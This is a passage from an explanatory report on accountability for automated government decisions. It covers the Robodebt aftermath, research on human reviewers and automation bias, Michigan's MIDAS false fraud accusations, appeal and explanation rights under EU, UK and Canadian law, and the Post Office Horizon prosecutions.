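Holding individuals to account took much longer. The Public Service Commission opened inquiries into 16 current and former officials after the Royal Commission reported, according to The Canberra Times. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of its report, but the anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate, according to Open Forum's *Learning the lessons from “robodebt”*. The anti-corruption commission began an investigation in April 2025 and published the results on 11 March 2026.

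The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the cabinet proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, partly by leaving the 2014 legal advice out of the first reply. The Commission found that the other four, including Morrison, Musolino and Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services until September 2017, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

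The NACC referred nobody for prosecution because the admissible evidence could not establish the alleged offences beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions made during the investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial. Obtaining explanations this way may still have served the public better than seeking only evidence usable at trial, although people who repaid debts they never owed may disagree. In their *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*, the ministers Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek announced that all the investigations following the Royal Commission were complete and that the government would table the sealed chapter.

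The government accepted 56 recommendations, in full or in principle. The Royal Commission's website lists 57, including one the government rejected, which was to repeal the freedom-of-information exemption for cabinet documents. By late 2024 the government had fully implemented 28 recommendations, according to the Australian Government's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms*. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission made no recommendations of its own because the reforms of the budget process and of agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman were already in place.

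Those reforms address what went wrong. The Royal Commission had recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that officials attach any related legal advice. Those requirements would have shown cabinet the lawyers' objection in 2015. The Commission had also recommended a legal duty on officials to assist the Ombudsman. Both measures still depend on officials disclosing the advice they have, but withholding it would now break an explicit rule.

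A law on automated decisions has made less progress. The Royal Commission wanted a consistent legal framework with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations and access to the business rules for independent experts. It also suggested a body to monitor and audit automated systems. The government promised a framework in November 2023 and held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 it was still planning to develop one, according to *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026). On 7 September the member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced her own bill. The mandatory framework does not yet exist, according to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (Kate Chaney MP, 2026).

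Some narrower rules have since been introduced. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) explains that from 10 December 2026, privacy policies must include key details about automated decisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) requires express legislative authority for any system that itself makes an administrative decision under legislation. The note is addressed to officials preparing a new law, and the officials behind Robodebt took steps to avoid preparing one.

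## Does a human reviewer keep someone answerable?

Adding a manual step did not make Robodebt lawful, but many governments have chosen the same remedy. Lawmakers often respond to worries about automated decisions by calling for a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in each decision and can usually overrule the system.

### What the reviewer is for

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers might want a human reviewer to play, and criticizes lawmakers for rarely saying which they intend.

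| Role | What the person is there to do | Example in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Catch errors, allow for unusual circumstances or counteract bias | Notice four wage reports for three months |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Calculate claims by hand during a breakdown |
| Justification | Give reasons for the decision | Explain the figure of 1,600 |
| Dignity | Treat the claimant as a person | Hear Ms Adler before refusing her |
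| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | Answer to the tribunal |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks | Sign a form |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Send out only as many refusals as he can read |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | Stay employed |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Enter a claim for someone over the phone |

Supporters of human review as a way to correct errors can point to Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to look for fraud. The system sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, and if nobody replied, the agency began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93 per cent of the system's accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a person had reviewed the case. Although the two sets of cases may have differed in other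 ways and 44 per cent is still a terrible error rate, a falsely accused worker would clearly have preferred human review to none.

Other supporters want a human reviewer even if the reviewer corrects no errors. Some European lawyers regard human involvement in important decisions as a fundamental right, because they think deciding from data alone treats the applicant as an object. A more modest argument is that a person can listen to applicants' circumstances and let them contest the decision. Human involvement may also make decisions more acceptable. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Martin and Waldman in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI contributed to them, although where the data came from mattered far more.

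One official can rarely correct errors, justify results and take the blame, because these roles have different requirements. An official who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who justifies a result must understand how the system reached it but doesn't need the power to change it, and one who is there only to take the blame needs neither.

The roles can also conflict. An official who listens to every claimant will not get through sixty refusals a day, and his manager may regard him as slow. To be able to take over when the software breaks down, he has to keep calculating incomes himself, which is the work the office bought the software to avoid. Staff who fear for their jobs have good reason to argue that they are there to catch errors, which makes it awkward to ask how many they catch.

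### Why reviewers miss errors

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes the basic difficulty with human review. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check the machine. Their skills also decline because they no longer do the work. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) adds that judging the quality of a prediction can be harder than making one.

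Suppose the benefits system decides 950 of 1,000 claims correctly. An official working alone would get 800 right, and his mistakes are unrelated to the system's. They will disagree about 230 claims, and he will be right about 40 of them and the system about 190. If he overrules the system every time they disagree, the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 200, and if he never overrules it, the number stays at 50. He can improve the results only if he has information that the system lacks or has misread, such as the dates on Ms Adler's wage reports.

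A reviewer who relies too heavily on the system may not look for such information at all. This automation bias can lead people to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm, or to follow its advice even when they could have seen that it was wrong. Green cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey showing that training and explicit instructions to check the system do not eliminate the bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it also occurs with newer AI tools, including those for medical diagnosis, and its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether the user is accountable. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes that complex tasks and time pressure may make it worse.

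Reviewers may also have good reason not to disagree. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe controlled drugs such as opioids. Its maker insists that the score, called NarxCare, does not replace the doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who overrules it risks prosecution for overprescribing, even though researchers worry that it wrongly flags cancer patients as people who go from doctor to doctor for drugs. Crootof and colleagues call this a double bind. Ms Adler's official faces a milder one. If he approves a claim with a score of 74 and it turns out to be fraudulent, his manager will ask why, but nobody is likely to ask about a refusal he confirmed.

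### What the experiments found

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how often medical experts give up a correct judgement after receiving advice from an AI system. The experts first estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and then saw the system's advice. The important question was whether the share was above or below 25 per cent. In 560 assessments, the experts switched to the system's answer to this question 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38.

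Those 38 cases are about 7 per cent of the total, but the total includes assessments in which the system gave good advice. The experts must therefore have given way more than 7 per cent of the time when they were right and the system was wrong. Under time pressure they gave way about as often, but their estimates were apparently worse. These figures are only descriptive, because filtering left too little data for the planned statistical tests.

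Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked whether people trust algorithms more than they trust other people. In three experiments, participants received either an algorithm's or a human expert's prediction of a teacher's performance, together with evidence that contradicted it. Neither the members of the public in the first two experiments nor the 1,345 civil servants in the third followed the algorithm more readily than the expert.

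In the second experiment, participants were also more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants didn't show this bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made them more alert to discrimination.

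These results are good evidence against the idea that officials defer to algorithms more than to human experts, but they are less reassuring about human review. If officials follow an expert's bad advice as readily as an algorithm's, a test that compares the two will show no automation bias, even though the person affected still gets the wrong decision.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) did find that people treated machines differently. Cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and members of the general public had to identify something and could then change their answer. Both groups changed it most often when they believed the advice came from an AI algorithm, especially a highly confident one, and least often when they believed it came from a human analyst with low confidence. These results may differ from the Dutch ones because people may expect a computer to be better at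 identifying things than at judging a teacher.

Outside experiments, people both accept algorithms' outputs when they shouldn't and overrule them when they shouldn't. Green reports that police in London believed a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overruled algorithms that recommended release, and often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. Green concludes that people are generally bad at knowing when to overrule an algorithm.

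Green's main counterexample comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate. An algorithm shows them a score for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined decisions for which this score was wrong, and Green accepts that staff overruled many of the errors. They presumably had the report itself to compare with the score, whereas Ms Adler's official had nothing comparable.

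### Who takes the blame?

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" compares the person nearest an accident to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. That person takes the blame, which protects the technology. The people who designed, bought or deployed the system may also escape blame, even if they were better able to prevent the accident.

Crootof and colleagues give the example of the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had been unreliable, so the captain used it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed several safeguards and let helmsmen at different stations transfer the steering to each other without noticing. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong one had control. The Navy charged the captain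 with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version of the system on its destroyers. It later decided to replace the touchscreens with physical controls. No one who developed or deployed the technology is known to have faced any consequences.

Something similar happened in Detroit after police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies that made the system and the police chief both blamed the investigators, whose work the chief called "sloppy". The investigation was careless. But the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and disciplining a detective does not require anyone to defend the department's decision to use it anyway.

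Crootof and colleagues accept that it can be fair to hold a reviewer responsible if he has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Ms Adler's official had the power but not the information or the time, and other people held most of the real authority. If the tribunal summoned him, he could truthfully say only that the score was above 70. Ms Adler would have his name but no explanation, and the manager and the company might never have to give one.

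### What the rules require

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on the human oversight of government algorithms, and divided them by their main demand:

- 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does.
- 14 emphasise that people have discretion, usually to overrule the system.
- 7 require "meaningful" human involvement.

The first of these demands is easy to evade. A law against solely automated decisions, read literally, would not cover Ms Adler's refusal, because an official confirmed it. European and British regulators have said that approval without real review doesn't count as human involvement, but Green found no document that defined what would make oversight meaningful.

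Green also objects that such rules make it easier to adopt a bad system. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS risk scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it does change sentences, it has to be good enough to do so. Relying on the judge's discretion doesn't establish whether the score is good enough.

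He would therefore require an agency to justify a high-stakes system before using it. The agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. It should not use one, for example, if the decision depends heavily on individual circumstances and the algorithm is unreliable. It would also need evidence that people can oversee the system, first from experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who will use it. Finally, it would publish its report and obtain approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

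This would move the demand for an explanation from the official to the people who chose the system. Santoro similarly proposes requiring vendors to show how a system stays within set limits before they win a government contract. But advance approval is only as reliable as the information behind it, as the Australian cabinet's approval of Robodebt showed. Publication would have helped, since lawyers outside the government could have asked how the department intended to calculate people's income.

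Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop the system.

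Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft because it gave the organisation using a system, the deployer, no oversight duties beyond following the provider's instructions. The final Act partly corrects this in Article 26, which requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But neither article limits the number of claims per reviewer or expressly requires the deployer to test whether reviewers catch errors.

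These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as the one in Ms Adler's benefits office, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

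### When review works

A reviewer needs evidence other than the score, and enough time to read it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) treats human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and has real power to overrule the recommendation or refer it to someone else. The paper is about scientific research, but the Allegheny staff's ability to overrule wrong scores suggests the same is true of casework.

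It also helps to decide before seeing the advice. Green cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) among the evidence that this can improve the decisions people make with an algorithm. The benefits office could hide the score until the official has worked out the claimant's income himself. This is only a partial solution, because the tumour experts had made their own estimates and still gave up 38 correct answers. A first opinion can also be wrong, and the Dutch police officers in *'Just like I thought'* trusted a system more when it agreed with their own opinion.

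Explanations are less useful than lawmakers hope. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021), explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, compares these results with later work. Chen and colleagues (2023) found that explanations based on examples improved decisions, but those that showed how much each factor had counted did not. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that people relied on language models' answers more appropriately when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. A line on the official's screen saying "income discrepancy: high" would probably make him more confident in the refusal, whereas a link to the four wage reports would let him discover the mistake.

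*Computer Says No* (2021) describes research showing that reviewers examine decisions more thoroughly when they expect to answer for them. This supports holding the official accountable for how he reviews, provided he has the means to do it properly. His manager would have to ask about the refusals he confirms as well as his approvals, or he would still be safer agreeing with the system.

The office should also decide what it wants the reviewer to do and test whether he can do it. American railway regulators require companies to record their assumptions about how people will perform, so that they can later compare those assumptions with experience. The regulators' task is easier in one respect, because everybody agrees that trains should not crash. It is much harder to measure whether a reviewer has protected somebody's dignity, but the office can measure whether its officials find errors.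 It could add some test claims with duplicate wage reports to their normal work and count how many they catch. How often they overrule the system would not show this, because they may overrule it wrongly.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, measures whether experts decide differently about the same person when the score is different. This doesn't require knowing the right decision. The benefits office could test its officials by giving two groups the same file, one with a score of 60 and the other with 74. If the first group mostly approves the claim and the second mostly refuses it, the score is determining the result, and a tribunal should direct its questions to the people who produced the score.

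## What can the person affected do about a wrong decision?

If the official doesn't notice the fourth wage report, Ms Adler has to get the refusal corrected herself. She knows what she earned, but the benefits office has told her almost nothing about how it reached a different figure.

### What an appeal needs

An appeal can fail long before a tribunal hears it. Ms Adler has to get through five steps:

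1. She has to learn that software was involved. Her letter mentions only official records, so she may assume that an official compared two figures, and ring her employer instead of the office.
2. She needs the reasons. Nobody has told her that the office calculated an income of 1,600, that this is an average, or that a score of 74 marked her claim for refusal.
3. She needs evidence. Her payslips show 1,200 a month, but the duplicate report is in the tax authority's database, where she wouldn't think to look.
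4. She has to reach someone who can change the result. The clerk who answers the phone can't. A tribunal can, but it may apply the same wrong rule as the office, as the highest Dutch administrative court did in the childcare benefits cases.
5. She has to do all this in time. She has a month to appeal, and if the tribunal then takes half a year, she may win after she has lost her flat.

Even if 80% of people got through each step, only about a third would get through all five, because 0.8⁵ is 0.33. The real share could be higher, since someone with a good adviser will probably manage every step. But then the result would depend on having an adviser as well as on being right.

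### False accusations in Michigan

Many people in Michigan failed at several of these steps at once. According to Government Technology, the state's unemployment agency ran its fraud software, MIDAS, without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, and the software decided cases going back as far as 2007. A person accused in 2014 might have had to show what she earned in a particular week seven years earlier. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency's notices in 2014 so inadequate that people could not appeal in time.

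Many of the accusations came from a shortcut much like the one in Robodebt. The agency averaged a person's wages over a quarter, so a roofer who lost his job after four weeks appeared to have hidden wages in the nine weeks he claimed benefits for.

The agency's often-quoted error rate of 93 per cent applies only to the cases the state reviewed. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and the state reviewed some of them and found that 93 per cent of those were wrong. The agency acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations from the period when the software worked alone. If those accusations make up the 93 per cent, the state reviewed about 21,500 cases.

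The agency separately reviewed about 28,000 further accusations that people had played some part in making. By May 2017 it had checked 14,454 of them and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 per cent, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). This is close to the 44 per cent that Crootof and colleagues give for cases a person had reviewed. If their figure is right, roughly two in three accusations across both groups were wrong. The agency was checking its own work, so some of the accusations it upheld may have been wrong too.

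The auditor's error rate of 92 per cent has yet another denominator, the number of appeals. Only 8 per cent of appeals ended with the fraud finding affirmed. Appeals are normally a poor guide to the overall error rate, because people who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. Here the error rate on appeal was almost the same as the overall rate, probably because nearly everyone the software accused on its own was innocent.

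Averaging wages over a quarter accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals in the second review. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed the practice, so the agency now withdrew any accusation based on it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages. Employers often didn't, and the agency then cleared the claimant because it lacked weekly figures, although the same lack had earlier helped to produce the accusation and nobody had learned anything new about when he worked.

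The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015, but finding the people it had wrongly accused took much longer. Someone accused in October 2013 could have waited more than three years, until December 2016, for the state to report the results of its first review. During that time, the agency could take money from their wages and tax refunds. It expected to finish the second review in July 2017. The computer system lasted even longer. The agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) describes technology from the time of Governor Snyder, who was in office when MIDAS started, as still "to be replaced".

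### How many errors do appeals correct?

Suppose a large agency makes 20,000 decisions a week and 2 per cent of them are wrong. In a year that comes to 20,800 wrong decisions. If 5 per cent of the people affected appeal and 80 per cent of them win, the number of corrected decisions is

20,000 × 52 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 832,

or 4 per cent of the errors. The other 19,968 remain. These numbers are invented, but an 80 per cent success rate is not far-fetched when Michigan's accusations failed in 92 per cent of appeals.

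| Share who appeal | Share of appeals that succeed | Errors corrected in a year | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 832 | 4% |
| 5% | 100% | 1,040 | 5% |
| 10% | 80% | 1,664 | 8% |
| 50% | 80% | 8,320 | 40% |

Doubling the number of people who appeal would correct another 832 decisions, compared with another 208 if the tribunal made no mistakes. An agency that wants appeals to work should therefore start with its letters and deadlines.

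Successful appeals are also a misleading measure of how well the software works. In this example the agency makes 20,000 decisions a week and loses 16 appeals. A manager who counted only those appeals would put the error rate at 0.08 per cent, a twenty-fifth of the true rate. If the letters became harder to understand, fewer people would appeal and the software would seem to have improved.

### European rights to an explanation

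European law helps mainly with the first two steps. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person state her case, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

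In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for organisations to avoid this rule by having a person sign off on an automated result. The case was about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A bank then decides whether to lend. SCHUFA could deny making an automated decision because it only supplied a number, and the bank could deny it because its staff made the choice. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

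In effect, the Court looked at real rather than formal authority. Ms Adler could argue that the official drew strongly on the fraud score, since he saw nothing else. But SCHUFA passed its scores to a separate company, whereas the benefits office scores its own claims. A court would therefore have to extend the ruling or find that the official was not really involved in the decision when he confirmed it.

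In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit check by the company Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). According to the Court's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used, and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, and it may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

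A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. A national law may not deny access as a general rule just because access would reveal a trade secret.

If the benefits office had to meet this standard, it could write to Ms Adler that it had added four wage reports of 1,200 and divided the total by three, and that with only three reports the result would have been 1,200. She would see the mistake at once, without anyone having to explain the numerical weights in the fraud model.

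But she has to ask for this explanation, and the GDPR normally gives an organisation a month to answer, or up to three in complicated cases. Her time to appeal may run out first. If the office refuses to explain, enforcing her right could take years. The Austrian customer, whose dispute was over a €10 phone contract, already had a final judgment that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, and she still had to go to another court to enforce it. A tenant behind with the rent would probably give up much sooner. The simplest remedy would be to put the explanation in the refusal letter and count the time to appeal from then.

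Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not solely automated, so an organisation can't avoid it by having an official approve the output. It covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system, if they significantly affect a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 does not oblige anyone to change the decision. The EU has also postponed the rules on such high-risk systems to December 2027, so the right is unlikely to be of much use before then. It applies only to AI, which would include the fraud model but probably not the program that added up the wage reports, because that program only follows rules that people wrote.

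### Prohibiting decisions or contesting them

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with rules that generally permit significant automated decisions, with stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so the rules might still apply when an official confirms sixty claims without reading them.

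The British rules are therefore clearer than the European ones in one respect. But unlike a prohibition, a right to contest protects only the people who use it. If 5 per cent of those affected contest their decisions, the other 95 per cent depend on the organisation to find its own mistakes.

The EU has considered a similar change in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that campaigned against the package, objected that it would make Article 22 weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission maintained that it did not intend to weaken protections, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

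The member states seem to have dropped the change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that it appeared to be gone from an early compromise text. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) does not include Article 22 in its list of changes to the GDPR. The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and negotiations can begin only after that. Article 22 remains in force in the meantime, but the final text has not been settled.

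### Canada's visa applicants

Canada has tried to make its automated systems accountable through disclosure. Departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about a system's risks and the measures against them. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares one of these assessments with what visa applicants wrote to each other on Reddit.

The assessment is about software that sorts visitor visa applications. The immigration department, IRCC, first used it in 2018 for applications from China and India and extended it to all other countries in January 2022, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*. The software approves the eligibility of some routine applicants and sorts the other applications by complexity. An officer still checks whether each applicant is admissible and makes the final decision. IRCC (2022) stated that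 the software never refuses an application or recommends refusing one.

IRCC rated the system's impact at level 2 of 4, or moderate. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, but only nine ask for a longer written answer.

| The assessment disclosed | It left out or gave little detail on |
|---|---|
| The software sorts applications by complexity | How it defines the levels of complexity |
| It uses personal data from several sources | Which facts about an applicant count |
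| It automates only favourable findings on eligibility | How the sorting affects the outcome of an application |
| IRCC tests for bias and keeps audit trails and records of overrides | Many of the documents themselves |

IRCC also published a 2018 review by Canada's National Research Council, which describes the model as a decision tree, a sequence of simple questions that leads to a result. The reviewers praised the model's transparency. They suggested trying more complex models too, but IRCC kept the decision trees because they are easier to explain. IRCC acknowledges on its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page that the review does not cover everything in the directive on automated decisions that Canada introduced in 2019.

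Applicants cannot understand the model because Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has not published the questions in its decision tree. The tree is simple enough for IRCC to explain to its reviewers. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives an example of one criterion: the software may treat an application as simple if Canada has approved a visit by the same person in the past ten years.

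Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums and used software to group them by topic. Three of the 42 topics were specifically about visitor visas, and these made up only about 5 per cent of the posts. In one of these topics, somebody asked about a friend who had been refused a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. IRCC had said his assets were insufficient for the purpose of his travel. He had reported having C$1,500 for his stay in Canada, and the poster asked whether that was too little. Nobody on the forum could know whether he needed more money or the officer had misunderstood the trip.

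Others tried to predict how long they would wait. One reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390, and another had just received an answer after 270. People also asked whether an American visa would shorten the wait. Applicants could get a rough idea of waiting times and of the documents that might help by comparing cases, but they could not find out how the software had sorted their applications or how much money would have been enough.

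The study is limited evidence about the software itself. People who post on Reddit don't represent all applicants, they rarely mentioned an algorithm, and the study doesn't establish that the software delayed anyone. The officers wrote the refusals, so better disclosure about the sorting might not have helped the man with the layover. But the study does provide good grounds to doubt that a completed questionnaire gives applicants the reasons they need.

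IRCC's officers do not learn which rules the software applied or what it found, which should keep them from relying on it too heavily. But this safeguard also means that an officer cannot explain to an applicant why her case went into a slower queue. A slow queue is difficult to appeal against in any case, because there is no refusal to challenge. IRCC's assessment treats refusals as reversible, but a reversal can come too late. One woman wanted her parents, whom IRCC had already refused once, with her when she gave birth in November, and a visa in January would not have helped her.

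### From one appeal to the whole system

An agency can lose appeal after appeal without changing its system, as happened with Robodebt. Audits do not depend on anyone complaining. If the agency with 20,800 errors a year has independent caseworkers recheck 500 randomly chosen decisions, they should find about ten errors, and nearly always between 4 and 16. That gives an estimated error rate of 0.8 to 3.2 per cent, which is imprecise but much better than the 0.08 per cent the manager would get by counting lost appeals. Michigan's reviews also established the scale of the false accusations there.

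A random sample easily misses rare errors. If a fault affects only 20 people a year, the chance that the sample of 500 includes one of them is about 1 per cent. If 5 per cent of them appeal and 80 per cent of those appeals succeed, the chance of at least one successful appeal is about 56 per cent. An auditor may also use the agency's own reading of the law and so count a wrong decision as correct, whereas a claimant's lawyer has good reason to question that reading.

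Group complaints have some advantages of both. Ten people refused by the benefits office might compare their records and notice that each had a corrected wage report. The applicants on Reddit also compared their cases, but they had only their letters and memories. Under the GDPR, people can request their own data and authorise a non-profit organisation to complain to the data protection authority for them. They still have to find each other, and only the office has all their names. Das and colleagues point out that people with unusual circumstances benefit less from shared experience.

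The Council's position on the GDPR might make such comparisons harder. It would let an organisation treat access requests as excessive if it can show abusive intent, for example when a person sends many similar requests only to cause damage. The change should not affect 150 claimants who each ask once to find an error, but an office could try to use it to delay them.

Appeals could correct far more errors if the agency used each successful one to look for similar errors. Suppose its 20,800 errors come from 40 software faults, each causing 520 wrong decisions. At the same rates as before, about 21 people affected by each fault would win an appeal every year. Any one of those appeals could lead the agency to the other 519 decisions, if the tribunal identifies the cause and the agency has kept the data. The 832 successful appeals would then be more than enough to correct nearly all the errors.

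Real errors are not so evenly distributed, and some have no common cause. But in Michigan's second review, a single practice accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals. An agency is unlikely to search voluntarily for other cases with the same cause, since it would have to pay people who have not complained. A statute or the tribunal's order would therefore have to require the search.

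## What can courts and regulators do when the cause is hidden?

Suppose Ms Adler wins her appeal after six months, but she has already lost her flat and sues for damages. In most legal systems she has to prove that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused her loss. She has her payslips and an eviction notice, but the company has the rule specification, the tax authority has the duplicate wage report, and only the manager knows why he set the threshold at 70.

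The law can help a claimant by making her opponents hand over evidence, by making them disprove what she would otherwise have to prove, or by holding one of them responsible whatever the technical cause. English criminal law instead made computer evidence harder to challenge, and the people who ran the country's post offices suffered as a result.

### The Post Office and its computer

In 1999 the Post Office began to introduce Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office expected them to cover any shortfall. Suppose Horizon shows that a branch should hold £12,000 in cash, but the safe contains £7,000. Either somebody took £5,000 or there is an error in the software. The sub-postmaster can recount the money, but the Post Office and Fujitsu have the records that would reveal a software fault. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted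 more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from this faulty system, according to the Law Gazette. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

Until its repeal in 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to prove that a computer had been operating properly before a court could admit its output, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* explains. The Post Office wanted this changed because prosecutions might fail on technical requirements alone. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997.

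Since then, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), English courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The old and new rules differ most when nobody knows whether the computer worked. In that case, section 69 kept the document out of court, whereas the presumption lets it be used against the defendant. Thimbleby points out in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that the presumption speeds up cases and spares the court a technical examination.

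A computer that is usually right can still be a poor basis for a conviction. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 sub-postmasters in 10,000 branches steal in a given year, and that Horizon wrongly reports a large shortfall in one honest branch in 200. It would then report about 50 false shortfalls alongside the 10 real ones. About five in six of the sub-postmasters with reported shortfalls would be innocent, even though Horizon made no such mistake in 99.5 per cent of honest branches. A court that presumes the computer was right has no reason to ask for the actual figures.

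It is less clear how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a sub-postmaster's case. The Ministry of Justice blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a different presumption would not have prevented.

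Signing accounts could also shift the burden of proof. In 2007 the High Court ordered Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington and had no lawyer, to pay a shortfall of about £26,000. The judge held that because Castleton had signed the branch accounts, he had to show they were wrong. The presumption that computers work properly probably did most of its harm in cases where nobody cited it, because prosecutors did not have to prepare evidence that Horizon worked.

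### Undoing the convictions

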